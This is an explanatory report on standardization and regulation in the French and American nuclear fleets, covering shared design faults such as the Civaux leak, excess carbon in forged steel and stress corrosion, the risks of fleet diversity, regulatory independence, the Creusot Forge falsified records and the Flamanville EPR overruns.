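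A more promising method is to study precursors, events that went part of the way toward an accident. For each one, analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the probability that the remaining defenses would also have failed, damaging the core. Ten events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each add up to 0.01 expected accidents, so a fleet can be scored even if it has had no accidents. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would have counted as a precursor to Three Mile Island.

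Precursor scores are comparable between countries only if analysts use similar models, but national regulators have built their own models. Ayoub (2022) presents general models from ETH Zurich for pressurized-water and boiling-water reactors, which analysts can adapt to major differences between plants. Adapting them matters most for the American fleet, where backup water supplies vary and the same fault could be more dangerous at one plant than at another. The scores would still depend on which events each country's operators reported.

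## What happens when many reactors share the same fault?

Reactors built to the same design share its faults, and shared faults have disrupted the French fleet three times since the late 1990s. The latest was corrosion that EDF found in late 2021, which probably cost the company more in one year than repeating designs had saved it during construction. A varied fleet is much less likely to lose many reactors at once, but it contains more separate faults, and each takes longer to appear. American plants also shared enough materials and suppliers that their variety protected them less than one might expect.

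According to *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF* (2026), a report by the French nuclear regulator ASNR (formed in 2025 by the merger of ASN and IRSN), similar reactors give EDF and the regulator solid experience, but a single defect in design, manufacture or maintenance could affect all of them. ASNR therefore expects EDF to work out quickly whether a defect at one reactor also exists at others.

### A leaking pipe at Civaux

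On the evening of 12 May 1998, operators at Civaux 1 found water leaking inside the reactor building. The reactor, an N4, had reached its first chain reaction less than six months earlier and had been shut down for five days. About 30 cubic meters of water an hour was leaking from the circuit that removes heat from the fuel after shutdown. The crew isolated the leak at about five the next morning, after some 300 cubic meters had escaped. The circuit has two independent halves, and the undamaged half kept the fuel cool. No water left the building, but the event was rated level 2 on the International Nuclear Event Scale.

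The cause was a crack 180 millimeters long through a pipe elbow. According to *Les relations internationales bilatérales* (1998), an issue of the magazine published by the regulator, ASN, EDF first blamed a manufacturing defect, but laboratory examination and the factory records ruled that out. EDF then concluded that the elbow had suffered thermal fatigue, in which repeated temperature changes crack the metal, and that the design of the N4 cooling circuit had made this more likely. Networks of fine cracks on the neighboring pipes supported the new explanation.

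Because the fault was in the design, it affected the whole N4 series, whereas a manufacturing defect might have affected only one elbow. EDF decided to unload the fuel from the two N4 reactors at Chooz as a precaution, and the regulator refused to let any N4 refuel until EDF had modified the circuit. In early July, less than two months after the leak, EDF and Framatome announced a new design.

All three finished N4 reactors were now out of service. At full power, each could have generated about 1.1 terawatt-hours a month, or 3.3 terawatt-hours together. The leak caused only part of the lost output, because the Chooz reactors had been shut since February for work on their turbines. The rest of the fleet kept running. EDF decided to check the 900- and 1,300-megawatt reactors too, although their cooling circuits were considerably different.

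EDF had started building all four N4s before it had operated one. Work on Civaux 2 began in 1991, five years before the first chain reaction at Chooz, so EDF had copied the faulty circuit before it could have learned of the problem. None of the four entered commercial operation until 2000.

Other shared faults affected more than one reactor series. In 1997, EDF found that aged rubber mounts had broken at Bugey 4 under the cabinets that power the reactor's automatic controls. The mounts protect the cabinets in an earthquake. ASN's *La sûreté nucléaire en 1998* (1999) reports similar damage at Fessenheim, Tricastin, Nogent, Saint-Alban and Blayais. At Cattenom, more than two thirds of the mounts of one type had cracked. The regulator thought every French reactor might have the problem but saw no immediate danger. EDF began repairing the worst-affected reactors while the others ran.

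### Too much carbon in the steel

The next large case began in April 2015, when ASN announced that the steel in the top and bottom of the vessel for the unfinished reactor at Flamanville contained too much carbon. When a large steel ingot cools, carbon collects in one part of it, and the forge has to cut that part away. If too much carbon remains, the steel is less tough, and an existing flaw could spread suddenly when cold water meets the hot metal.

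The regulator asked EDF to look for the same problem in reactors already running. EDF found that 18 of its 58 reactors had steam generators whose bowl-shaped bottom sections might contain too much carbon. Creusot Forge in Burgundy and Japan Casting & Forging Corporation had forged these parts. Some of the Japanese ones contained almost 0.4 percent carbon, instead of the expected 0.2 percent or so.

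The 18 reactors included both 900-megawatt units and N4s, which have very different designs. The fault had followed the supplier, so EDF's division of its fleet into series gave no protection. (Investigators also found falsified records at Creusot Forge, which is a separate problem of oversight.)

In October 2016, ASN ordered EDF to inspect the last five of these reactors within three months, which meant shutting them down at the start of winter. That autumn EDF lowered its forecast of the year's nuclear output from 395–400 terawatt-hours to 378–385. The cut of about 16 terawatt-hours is roughly what two large reactors generate in a year. Other long shutdowns caused part of the cut.

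EDF kept the original steel parts. It measured their carbon, calculated that they would still hold in an accident, and limited how quickly operators could heat or cool the reactors. ASN began allowing restarts in December 2016, and the last inspections ran into early 2017. The shutdowns were therefore mostly due to uncertainty. Nobody had shown that the parts were dangerous, but EDF could not prove they were safe without stopping many reactors at about the same time.

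### Corrosion in the emergency cooling pipes

The third case involved stress corrosion, the slow cracking under stress that had already damaged EDF's vessel heads. Engineers knew it could affect stainless steel but did not expect it in the pipes that connect the emergency cooling systems to the reactor circuit. According to slides for an NRC public meeting (2024), EDF found the first cracks by accident.

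In October 2021, during Civaux 1's ten-year inspection, EDF used ultrasound to check welds for thermal fatigue, the mechanism behind the 1998 leak. It found signs of damage near welds on the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor if the normal coolant escapes. EDF assumed this was thermal fatigue until it cut out the pipes and laboratory tests showed stress corrosion. The ultrasonic method was less good at finding stress corrosion than thermal fatigue, and ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* suggests that inspectors may have dismissed earlier signs of it as false readings.

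EDF shut Civaux 2 in November to inspect it early. In December it also shut the two Chooz reactors, where earlier inspections had produced readings of the kind now in doubt. EDF's shares fell 13 percent on the news (Global Construction Review, *EDF shuts down reactors on discovery of pipe defects*). Then a ten-year inspection at Penly, a P'4 plant, found similar cracks. EDF drew up a list of reactors of all three sizes to check in order of priority (EDF 2022).

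EDF could not let these reactors run until their next planned shutdowns, because the fault also threatened the backups within each one. A reactor can survive a break in one of these pipes, since the other half of the emergency system still injects water. But IRSN (2021) warned that the system might fail to cool the core if several pipes broke at once. An earthquake could strain all the cracked pipes together, and so could an accident that started the emergency system and sent cold water into hot pipes.

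**Lost output in 2022.** By May 2022, EDF had twelve reactors out of service for corrosion checks or repairs. It cut its forecast of nuclear output for the year to 280–300 terawatt-hours, from 330–360 at the start of the year. It estimated that the shortfall would reduce its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization by 18.5 billion euros. Using the midpoints of the two forecasts, that is about 340 euros per megawatt-hour lost, several times the usual price of electricity, at a time when gas was scarce and Russia had invaded Ukraine that February.

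EDF generated 279 terawatt-hours that year, just below the forecast, and its capacity factor was about 52 percent. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in about forty years. As many as 32 reactors were shut at once, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n’est plus un problème selon l’ASNR*. Corrosion caused only part of the loss, because many reactors were closed for ordinary maintenance that the pandemic had delayed.

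The bill was still very large compared with what standardization had saved. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimates imply that long runs saved 14 percent, or roughly 14 billion euros in 2022 prices for a fleet that cost 72.9 billion euros in 2010 prices. This leaves out what EDF saved by building faster, and a varied fleet would have had faults of its own. But the comparison shows that a shared fault in a bad year can cancel decades of savings.

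The corrosion mostly affected the four N4s and the twelve P'4s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. French engineers had departed furthest from the Westinghouse design in those two series. The layout of the pipes seems to matter because it determines how hot and cold water meet and how much stress the welds carry. The older 900-megawatt reactors, which make up more than half of the fleet, were mostly unaffected. If EDF had built all 56 of its current reactors from the older generations to the P'4 design, the winter of 2022 would have been much worse. ASN noted in its report for 2024 that foreign pressurized-water reactors did not seem to have the corrosion problem on a similar scale.

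Design only partly explained the cracking. The deepest crack, at Penly 1 in 2023, went 23 millimeters into a 27-millimeter pipe wall and extended a quarter of the way around the pipe. EDF had considered that line safe because of its shape. But builders had repaired the weld twice during construction, which could have left extra stress in the metal, according to a notice in Laka's archive. Pipes built to the same design can have different welds, so EDF could not assess them all by inspecting just one.

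By early 2026, EDF had checked more than 1,200 welds and found over 80 cracks deeper than 2 millimeters, as well as about ten caused by thermal fatigue. It expected to have checked about 55 percent of the at-risk welds in the two main systems by the end of the year. In 2025 it found new cracks in pipes it had replaced in 2022, so replacement had evidently not removed the cause, which engineers still do not fully understand. Révolution Énergétique lists the shape of the circuits, oxygen dissolved in the water and frequent changes in power as possible factors.

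EDF has therefore moved from emergency repairs to long-term management. It has begun squeezing vulnerable pipes with a metal collar, a method from the United States that compresses the inner surface of the weld so that cracks are less likely to open. It also plans to install instruments at several reactors to study how water moves through the pipes. ASNR considers the situation under control because EDF knows which pipes are sensitive and can inspect and replace them. In January 2026 the regulator's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, said that stress corrosion would be part of the life of the plants. ASNR planned to give its view of EDF's long-term inspection strategy in the autumn.

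Corrosion still causes delays. In September 2026, EDF extended a shutdown at Gravelines 5 by seven weeks, to 25 January 2027, after finding signs of corrosion, according to a Bloomberg story reposted by nuclear-news, *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs* (2026). The story does not specify the type of corrosion. Gravelines 5 is a 900-megawatt reactor, so stress corrosion in the same pipes there would be a concern for other plants too.

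### One design or eight?

A simple calculation shows what a fleet gains and loses by using more designs. France operates 56 reactors besides the new one at Flamanville. Suppose each design has a 10 percent chance of having a serious hidden fault, a fault affects every reactor of that design, and faults in different designs are independent. The table divides the 56 reactors equally among one, two, four or eight designs.

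| Designs | Reactors of each | Average number affected | Chance of some fault | Chance that half or more are affected | Chance that all are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 5.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 28 | 5.6 | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 14 | 5.6 | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 7 | 5.6 | 57% | 0.5% | about 1 in 100 million |

Variety replaces a small chance of a fault in every reactor with a larger chance of a fault in some of them, while the average number of reactors affected stays the same. The fleet with eight designs will probably have a serious fault somewhere, since the chance that all eight are sound is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. But losing half of the fleet requires faults in at least four designs at once. Having two designs does little to prevent this, because a fault in either one affects half of the reactors.

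The average number of reactors lost is the same with one design or eight, but the costs usually are not. A grid can replace a few missing reactors with imports, gas plants and spare capacity. Suppose it can cover the loss of 14 reactors but no more. With one design, it has a 10 percent chance of being 42 reactors short, for an average shortage of 4.2. With eight designs, the average shortage is 0.3. The same effect appeared in France in 2022, when EDF had to buy power in a market that its own reactor closures had tightened.

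One advantage of a single design is that a fault shared by more reactors is usually discovered sooner. Suppose a hidden fault appears on average once in 100 reactor-years. If all 56 reactors have it, the first case appears after about 1.8 years on average (100 ÷ 56), and EDF can then check the other 55. If only seven reactors have it, the first case takes about 14 years on average (100 ÷ 7).

Over 40 years, the fleet with eight designs would also have an expected 0.75 or so first appearances of a serious fault, compared with about 0.1 for the single-design fleet. Each would surprise the crew on duty. If that makes first appearances dangerous, uniformity could prevent accidents even while making mass closures more likely. This assumes that the owner fixes the other reactors promptly. EDF did so after the 1998 leak but not after the first warnings about flooding at Blayais.

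Faults caused by ageing take longer to discover. Cracks that take twenty years to grow will not appear in year two, however many reactors are running, and they may then appear in many reactors of similar age within a few years. The corrosion at Civaux 1 was discovered 24 years after the reactor's first chain reaction, and EDF soon found it in older reactors too. The single fleet gets much less warning of such faults than the calculation suggests.

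The table also uses the same 10 percent chance of a hidden fault in every row, which favors variety. An industry with eight designs has to divide its engineers and inspectors among them, so each design may receive less scrutiny. If that raised the chance from 10 to 15 percent, the average number of reactors affected would rise from 5.6 to 8.4.

### How independent were the American plants?

The protection in the table depends heavily on the designs' faults being independent. Suppose half of each design's risk comes from a material or part that all eight designs use. Each design still has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, but there is a 5 percent chance that the shared material or part is faulty in all 56 reactors. The chance that half or more of the fleet is affected rises from 0.5 to about 5 percent. By this measure, eight designs would be only twice as safe as one, instead of twenty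 times as safe.

American plants had many designers, who often specified the same materials. The nickel alloy that cracked in French vessel heads also cracked at American plants with reactors from two competing vendors, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox.

In another example, stress corrosion cracked stainless steel cooling pipes at many American boiling-water reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, although several architect-engineers had designed the plants. American engineers developed the squeezing method for those pipes. France could borrow that remedy forty years later partly because American reactors of a different type had the problem first.

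Suppliers of smaller items also sold to many different plants. In 1992 the NRC warned that Thermo-Lag, a fire-resistant material, had failed fire tests. Dozens of American plants, with different reactors and architect-engineers, had put it around their safety cables. In January 2017, after the French findings on forged steel, the NRC published a list of 17 American reactors with parts from Creusot Forge.

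Counting vendors is therefore a poor way to measure how varied a fleet is. A utility that wanted independence would have to check who made the steel, the valves and the cable insulation, and there may be only a few companies that can make the largest parts. The same calculation applies to AI models that many customers share.

The variety among American plants still limited the spread of faults in design and layout. A mistake in one plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps, for example, would often not have existed at the next plant. But the same variety made it harder to know which plants needed a repair.

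### When variety is worth its cost

Variety may also help an industry by letting it try several designs and keep the best. David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, describe a trade-off between building several designs to find out which is better and repeating a single design to learn to build and run it well. Their argument assumes that nobody can tell in advance which design is best, that experience reveals it, and that the industry builds its fleet in stages, so the results of one stage can guide the next. Under these conditions, the best plan can be to start with variety and standardize later.

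An example with invented figures shows when this saves money. Suppose an industry will build four reactors now and twenty later. Each design is equally likely to cost 10 percent less or 10 percent more than average, and the industry learns which by building the first reactor of that design. Costs also fall by 8 percent each time the number of reactors built to a design doubles, the rate implied by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimates. The first reactor of an average design costs 100.

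With a single design, the 24 reactors cost 1,833 on average. If the industry instead builds four designs and then repeats the best, it learns less from the first stage, because it has built the chosen design once rather than four times. But there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of the four designs is cheap, and the total averages 1,793, about 2 percent less.

| Case | One design throughout | Four designs, then the best |
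|---|---|---|
| Designs differ by 10%, twenty later reactors | 1,833 | 1,793 |
| Designs differ by 5%, twenty later reactors | 1,833 | 1,860 |
| Designs differ by 10%, four later reactors | 684 | 716 |

Building a variety of designs is the worse choice when the designs are nearly alike, because there is little to discover, or when few reactors follow, because there are few chances to use what the industry has learned. The example also counts only construction costs. If some designs have serious hidden faults, a trial stage is more valuable, since it may reveal them before the industry has built twenty copies.

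Longer trials reveal more faults. The N4's faulty cooling circuit failed within months of startup at Civaux, so a short pause after the first N4s could have kept EDF from copying it. The corrosion in the P'4 and N4 pipes took more than two decades to find. No country that needed power could have waited that long before choosing a design, and even a careful trial would not have revealed it.

France did little experimenting of its own with light-water reactors. The fragmented American industry had already done much of the trial work, so EDF could drop the boiling-water type without building one.

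China is the clearest case of a country that began with variety. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied the model when China had three reactors running and eight under construction, from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors. The mixture was partly an unplanned result of how the plants were financed. Rothwell argued that the strategy could still count as "optimal experimentation" if China set up a program to learn as much as possible from the differences and later standardized on one design. That could mean operating the plants under construction before choosing a standard.

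China bought American AP1000 and French EPR reactors in the following decade rather than settling on one design. It later concentrated most of its orders on its own Hualong One and a Chinese version of the AP1000. Its fleet is therefore more varied than the French one, but its newer reactors come in longer runs of the same design.

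## Who checked EDF's work, and who checked the US utilities?

While EDF was building its fleet, a small office in the French Ministry of Industry oversaw reactor safety, mostly through private discussions with EDF and the CEA. American utilities faced a separate commission, detailed written rules, public hearings and lawsuits. France made its regulator independent only after EDF had finished the fleet. Regulators in both countries failed to detect false records, in France for almost fifty years.

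### A small office and a private discussion

Mangeon and Pallez (2017), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, reconstructed the early French system from about 300 archive documents. France had no separate nuclear safety regulator before 1973. For its first nuclear plant, at Chinon, EDF wrote a report on the dangers and protective measures, which CEA experts reviewed. The two organizations sometimes reached a standoff, so in 1968 the government formed a joint group to judge EDF's plants, with experts from the CEA, the ministry and EDF itself.

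In 1973 the French government created a regulator, the Service central de sûreté des installations nucléaires (SCSIN), and in 1976 it set up a safety institute inside the CEA to do the technical analysis. The SCSIN had a small staff with little technical competence, and its first offices were on the CEA's site at Saclay. The regulator, the institute and EDF all came under the Ministry of Industry, which was trying to speed up construction.

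The SCSIN issued few binding rules. Between 1977 and 1984 the minister sent EDF five letters setting out the main safety options for its next plants. The ministry did not publish them, and they imposed no obligations. In the 1977 letter, the minister proposed that the chance of a reactor causing unacceptable consequences should be at most one in a million per year. At that limit, 58 reactors running for 40 years would have about a 1 in 430 chance of causing such consequences. EDF replied that the recommendation was "not well founded" and premature. In March 1978 the ministry wrote back that its figures were only orders of magnitude.

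By the mid-1980s the SCSIN had also published about thirty "fundamental safety rules", but the CEA and EDF had drafted them. Mangeon and Pallez count nearly a hundred guides issued by the American regulator by the end of the 1970s, and others count more. French engineers called their method "technical dialog", and foreign observers called it "French cooking".

Mangeon and Pallez think the ministry probably also kept technical rules non-binding to avoid public hearings and disputes with opponents. Opponents sued to annul building permits, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, dismissed their cases. In 1978, EDF's chairman complained that protest had delayed plants by two years on average. EDF was building its CP1 reactors in about five and a half years, so most of any such delay must have come before construction started.

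France also borrowed American regulations, which the French experts used to judge EDF's safety reports for the first reactors, at Fessenheim and Bugey. In the mid-1970s, South Africa's power company criticized the French bid to supply its Koeberg plant because France's own regulations were weak. Framatome won the contract anyway, and in 1978 it and EDF began publishing a French design code.

### From ministry office to independent authority

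The French regulator gained independence slowly. A larger directorate, still within the government, replaced the SCSIN in the early 1990s. Its head from 1993, André-Claude Lacoste, sometimes publicized problems to put pressure on EDF. After the leak at Civaux and other incidents, a 1998 report by the member of parliament Jean-Yves Le Déaut recommended a safety authority outside the ministries and a technical institute outside the CEA.

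In 2002 the government separated the institute from the CEA and renamed it IRSN. A 2006 law created ASN as an independent authority whose decisions were legally binding and public. In 2017 Mangeon and Pallez found that many old practices remained. The joint expert group had survived, and ASN was replacing the informal safety rules only gradually. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, ASN became more willing to use its powers.

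In February 2023 the government proposed to merge IRSN into ASN. France was planning new reactors, and the government wanted faster technical reviews. It also argued that a single body would have stronger skills and more independence, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Deputies blocked a first attempt that spring, but parliament passed the merger in a law of 21 May 2024. The new body, ASNR, combined 1,600 IRSN employees with 500 from ASN, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale.

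Unions at both organizations objected to the merger, warning that it would disrupt the work just as the government was reviving nuclear construction, Batinfo reported. CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* argues that whoever assesses a risk should not work under whoever decides what to do about it. An expert may soften an assessment that would embarrass a superior. Under the old arrangement, the public could also compare IRSN's published opinion with ASN's decision.

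ASNR's internal rules of January 2025 set out where expert assessment ends and decision-making begins, and during the year it settled how it would publish its experts' opinions. These rules could preserve much of the old separation, but they now depend on the management of a single organization. In its first year, ASNR had 325 inspectors and a budget of 380 million euros, according to its own presentation (ASNR, 2025).

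### The American commission

The United States separated regulation from promotion much earlier. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission did both. Congress then gave licensing and inspection to the NRC, led by five commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The new agency was independent of the nuclear program but still subject to politics. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC has never been fully independent of the rest of the government. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

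In the United States, people whose interests a plant might affect could request a licensing hearing before a three-member board, where they could present evidence and question the utility's witnesses. They could then challenge the NRC's decision in a federal appeals court. The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 forced the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, to rewrite its environmental review rules, but in 1978 the Supreme Court held that judges could not impose hearing procedures beyond those the law required.

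State and local governments could also stop a plant. On Long Island, the county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning for Shoreham. In 1989 its owner agreed to give up the finished plant, which never ran commercially.

The detailed American rules partly reflected the structure of the industry. A French safety official told a course at the IAEA in 1976 that American authorities were "very directive", and linked this to the diversity of the country's electricity producers. The French ministry could write to one company that designed all of its own plants, while the NRC needed rules that dozens of companies, with different engineers and different plants, would all interpret the same way.

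### Did weak regulation make France fast?

French officials believed their system saved years. One calculated in 1974 that an American permit could take two years of procedures, and concluded that the regulator had "probably gone too far, too fast". In a 1977 note, EDF wanted French regulators to limit requests for further studies and to avoid raising new challenges with each new group of plants. This helped EDF keep its designs stable, while American builders often had to redo work when rules changed during construction.

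Devanney credits the French success to the lack of an independent regulator rather than to standardization. He writes that EDF "self-regulated" until the 1990s and that French nuclear power was doomed once an independent regulator emerged. He argues that an organization responsible for affordable, reliable electricity weighs costs against risks, while an agency responsible only for preventing radioactive releases does not.

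The dates only partly fit this. Construction times rose with each French series, and EDF had started even the slow N4s by 1991, long before the regulator left the government. Orders had also dried up by then because France had too much capacity. American rules began to multiply in 1971 under an agency that also promoted nuclear power, so costs could rise without an independent regulator.

Devanney's best evidence is Flamanville 3, the only reactor France has started building since ASN's creation, which took 17 years, from 2007 to 2024. But EDF had not started building a reactor in the 16 years before 2007. In *La sûreté des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (2017), Le Déaut and Sido recall that parliamentary reports had warned in 1991, 1998 and 2001 that the industry would lose its skills during a long pause. They think the troubles at Flamanville confirmed those fears. We can't tell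 from one reactor how much of the delay came from lost skills and how much from stricter supervision.

In France, standardization and light regulation made each other easier, though Devanney treats them as rival explanations. A single letter from the ministry could settle the safety options for a whole series of reactors because one company would build them all. Savings from repetition also appear among French reactors that had the same regulator, although the estimates are fragile.

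James Jasper, writing in Resources, thinks the argument for weaker regulation reverses cause and effect. He argues that France could regulate lightly because EDF managed its plants well. In his view, giving American utilities the same freedom would have been disastrous because many were badly run. The cheap plants that Commonwealth Edison and Duke Power built under American rules suggest he is at least partly right.

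### Falsified records at Creusot Forge

EDF, a state company with a friendly regulator, might also have kept its problems quiet. Jasper reports that French critics accused it of being very reluctant to admit faults, because a fault that justified shutting one plant could justify shutting them all. When cracks appeared in steel support tubes in 1979, EDF's unions and the government's committee on nuclear information attacked its secrecy. France's unions partly made up for the lack of outside challengers. The CFDT in particular raised technical issues that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and EDF often took its complaints seriously.

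The falsified records at Creusot Forge are a harder test. The forge, in Burgundy, made large steel parts for reactors and had belonged since 2006 to Areva, the state-controlled group that then owned Framatome. In early 2015, at about the time ASN announced the excess carbon in the Flamanville vessel, faulty strength tests came to light in the forge's laboratory. Areva ordered an outside audit. ASN (2016) judged the first review "relatively superficial" because it went back only to 2010, and asked Areva to extend it back to at least 2004.

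In early 2016, the second review found manufacturing files that workers had marked with two bars, containing results that differed from those customers had received. Areva counted 430 barred files among more than 9,000. Of the barred files, 283 concerned nuclear parts, including 88 cases in EDF's operating reactors and 19 at Flamanville 3. The oldest dated from 1965.

Some of the changes hid parts that failed the rules. For a new steam generator meant for Gravelines 5, the forge measured the steel's resistance to impact at 42, 42 and 165 joules. The rules required at least 60, and the file sent to ASN gave 98, 120 and 165. In another case, workers should have cut 22 percent off a steel ingot to remove impurities, but cut 10 percent and recorded 23. At Fessenheim 2, a steam generator already in service contained a part from an ingot that workers had not cut enough. ASN suspended the generator's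 certificate, and the reactor stayed shut for almost two years.

Areva's *Quality status update* (2016) credits the company's own quality department with the discovery, while ASN writes that it prompted the review. EDF's managers told parliament that suspicious results from EDF's laboratory had also helped prompt the audits. EDF itself found the Gravelines 5 case, in a file without bars, when it reread the records before installing the part. This showed that looking for barred files was not enough, and Areva extended the review to about 6,000 nuclear files.

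Pierre-Franck Chevet, ASN's president, told parliament in October 2016 that Areva's checks on the forge, EDF's checks on Areva, and ASN's own inspections had all failed to detect the practice. ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017) lists 49 inspections at the site since 2005. EDF had staff stationed at the forge, but they compared Areva's certificates with the code, so a false certificate with acceptable numbers passed.

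The campaign group WISE International says that EDF, Areva and ASN had known since at least 2005 that the forge could not make parts of the required quality. ASN has published letters it sent to EDF or Areva about the forge from December 2005 onward. The letters show that ASN was concerned about quality, but not that it knew the forge was altering results.

The case gives only limited support to the idea that a dominant state company hid its faults. The supplier deceived EDF as well as the regulator, and the deception began before EDF had ordered its standard fleet. Most of the barred files concerned other countries or other industries. American reactors also contained parts from the forge, and the NRC, despite its more distant relationship with the industry, had not exposed the deception either. The French arrangement did add a reliance on a short chain of familiar firms, each checking the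 paperwork of the one before.

The cleanup was much stricter than anything the SCSIN could have imposed. ASN referred the matter to the public prosecutor and led an inspection of the forge with American, British, Canadian, Chinese and Finnish inspectors. It also required EDF to review each reactor's manufacturing files before restarting it. By September 2017, EDF had reviewed the files of twelve reactors and found 601 deviations, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). Power Magazine later reported that the reviews had not yet found any part in EDF's reactors unfit for service.

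ASNR ended its special surveillance of the forge in August 2025. In April 2026, its inspectors learned that the forge had abolished the committee that reviewed early signs of quality problems. Framatome had not mentioned the change when it met with ASNR two weeks earlier. In its *Contrôle de la fabrication des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (2026), ASNR asked Framatome to explain why it had dropped the committee and to show that the new procedure was as good.

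### American oversight failures

The NRC also had to rely on records written by the companies it regulated. In 1980 a private detective reported bad welds at the Zimmer plant in Ohio, where the utility had hired him to look into time-card cheating. The NRC at first dismissed most of his claims. A second investigation found false quality records, and in November 1982 the agency stopped work on the plant. The owners abandoned the reactor in 1984, when it was about 97 percent complete.

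At Millstone in Connecticut, an engineer complained in the early 1990s that the owner had for years been moving all of a reactor's fuel into the storage pool sooner than its license allowed. NRC staff had known of the practice and let it continue. The agency acted forcefully only after the engineer's story became a national scandal in 1996.

The NRC's handling of Davis-Besse in 2001 comes closest to the usual charge against the French system, that the regulator protects the company. The agency let the plant postpone an inspection of its cracked reactor head, and its inspector general concluded in 2002 that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The owner had also misled the agency about earlier inspections. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements and agreed to pay $28 million.

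Formal independence did not prevent these failures. Insiders or outsiders brought the problems at Zimmer and Millstone to the NRC, and the American system at least let them turn to Congress, the courts and the press as well. But Jasper notes that American whistleblowers had no organization behind them, while a French worker could take a complaint to a powerful union.

### One company or fifty

A regulator of one company has to rely heavily on that company's knowledge. In the 1970s only EDF, Framatome and the CEA understood French reactors well enough to write the rules for them. Today's regulator, ASNR, has far more expertise of its own, but EDF still does most of the tests and calculations, and ASNR reviews them. In 2016 the carbon and Creusot cases each needed a large share of the available specialists. ASN had about ten people working full time on both cases, and IRSN had about ten more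 on the carbon problem.

Closing reactors is also harder when one design supplies much of the country's power. Chevet warned in 2014 that France needed a plan for losing many reactors at once, but two years later the government had still not presented one. ASN ordered the 2016 carbon inspections, but it had to consider the winter electricity supply in any such order.

The NRC can close a plant with much less effect on the country. The power grid coped with the long shutdowns of the late 1990s, for example. But the agency's job is harder because it oversees so many companies and designs. In the 1980s it was responsible for more than 100 plants, run by 50 utilities and designed by 17 architect-engineers. Inspectors who reviewed one plant's backup cooling might learn little about the next plant's, and they could miss a badly run utility while dealing with another. The utilities' own institute,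 INPO, took on part of this work. Jasper wanted regulators to go further and screen out utilities incapable of running a reactor, or have specialist companies run plants for several owners.

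## Was the small number of producers the cause?

The small number of producers helped France build quickly, but it was probably not the main cause. EDF built fastest when it ordered familiar designs without a break, which a single buyer could do more easily than dozens. The same companies took 17 years to build a new design at Flamanville after a long pause. Japan, with ten nuclear utilities and three reactor vendors, built faster than France.

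France and the United States differed more in their buyers than in their vendors. France had one utility that designed its own plants, while the United States had about fifty utilities that mostly hired engineering firms. In the government's count of May 1980, Westinghouse and General Electric accounted for 71 percent of all American reactors in operation, under construction or on order. A Herfindahl index based on vendors' shares instead of reactor models is about 0.29 for American reactor supply, barely above the 0.25 that four equal vendors would give. The index for France is 1 because it had one vendor, but that vendor's part was only about a tenth of the investment in a plant.

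### Flamanville 3: the same companies without a series

Framatome and the German company Siemens began working together on a new reactor in the late 1980s. Their design, the EPR (European Pressurized Reactor), combined features of the French N4 and the latest German plants. In May 2006, EDF decided to build one at Flamanville in Normandy to preserve the industry's skills and try the design before ordering a series to replace its oldest reactors. It did not need more electricity at the time. EDF was again the owner and architect-engineer, and Framatome, by then part of Areva, again supplied the reactor.

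EDF poured the first concrete for the Flamanville EPR in December 2007 and expected to finish in 54 months. In 2019 EDF's chairman asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, to find out what had gone wrong. The table lists EDF's announcements as given in Folz (2019), *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville*.

| Announced | Construction cost (billion euros) | Expected completion |
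|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | 3.3 (2005 prices) | Commercial operation in June 2012 |
| December 2008 | 4.0 (2008 prices) | Grid connection at the end of 2012 |
| July 2010 | 5.0 (2008 prices) | Grid connection in 2014 |
| July 2011 | 6.0 (2011 prices) | Grid connection in 2016 |
| September 2015 | 10.5 (2015 prices) | Fuel loading at the end of 2018 |
| October 2019 | 12.4 (2015 prices) | Fuel loading at the end of 2022 |

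EDF connected the reactor to the grid on 21 December 2024, 204 months after the first concrete. EDF's last estimate of the construction cost was 13.2 billion euros in 2015 prices, about three and a half times the 2006 estimate, adjusted for inflation. That is roughly 8,100 euros per kilowatt, also about three and a half times the cost per kilowatt of Chooz, the most expensive pair of reactors in the earlier fleet. Both per-kilowatt figures include engineering.

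EDF's figure leaves out interest and several of the owner's other expenses, such as the first load of fuel. The Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025) includes them and puts the total at 23.7 billion euros in 2023 prices. This equals 20.4 billion in 2015 prices, according to NEI Magazine, so the items EDF left out make up about a third of the total.

The reactor first reached full power in December 2025. EDF scheduled its first full inspection for autumn 2026 and expected it to last almost a year. It planned to replace the vessel head then, because the steel contains too much carbon.

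Folz thought the original estimate was unrealistic. EDF had needed 142 months to get from first concrete to fuel loading at the first N4 reactor and 98 months at the last, yet it promised to do the same for the EPR, a larger and more complicated reactor, in 54. An EPR uses 1.8 times as much concrete as an N4 and has four independent safety systems instead of two.

EDF also started building Flamanville before it had finished the design. When it poured the first concrete, its managers believed that 40 percent of the engineering was done and that 3 million of the 5 million planned hours remained. The engineering eventually took more than 20 million hours. Engineers made about 4,500 changes during construction, which led to eight versions of the overall design. Folz thought a well-prepared project should need no more than three. Many of the changes came from EDF's own unfinished work, whereas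 outside rules had forced many of the changes at American plants in the 1970s.

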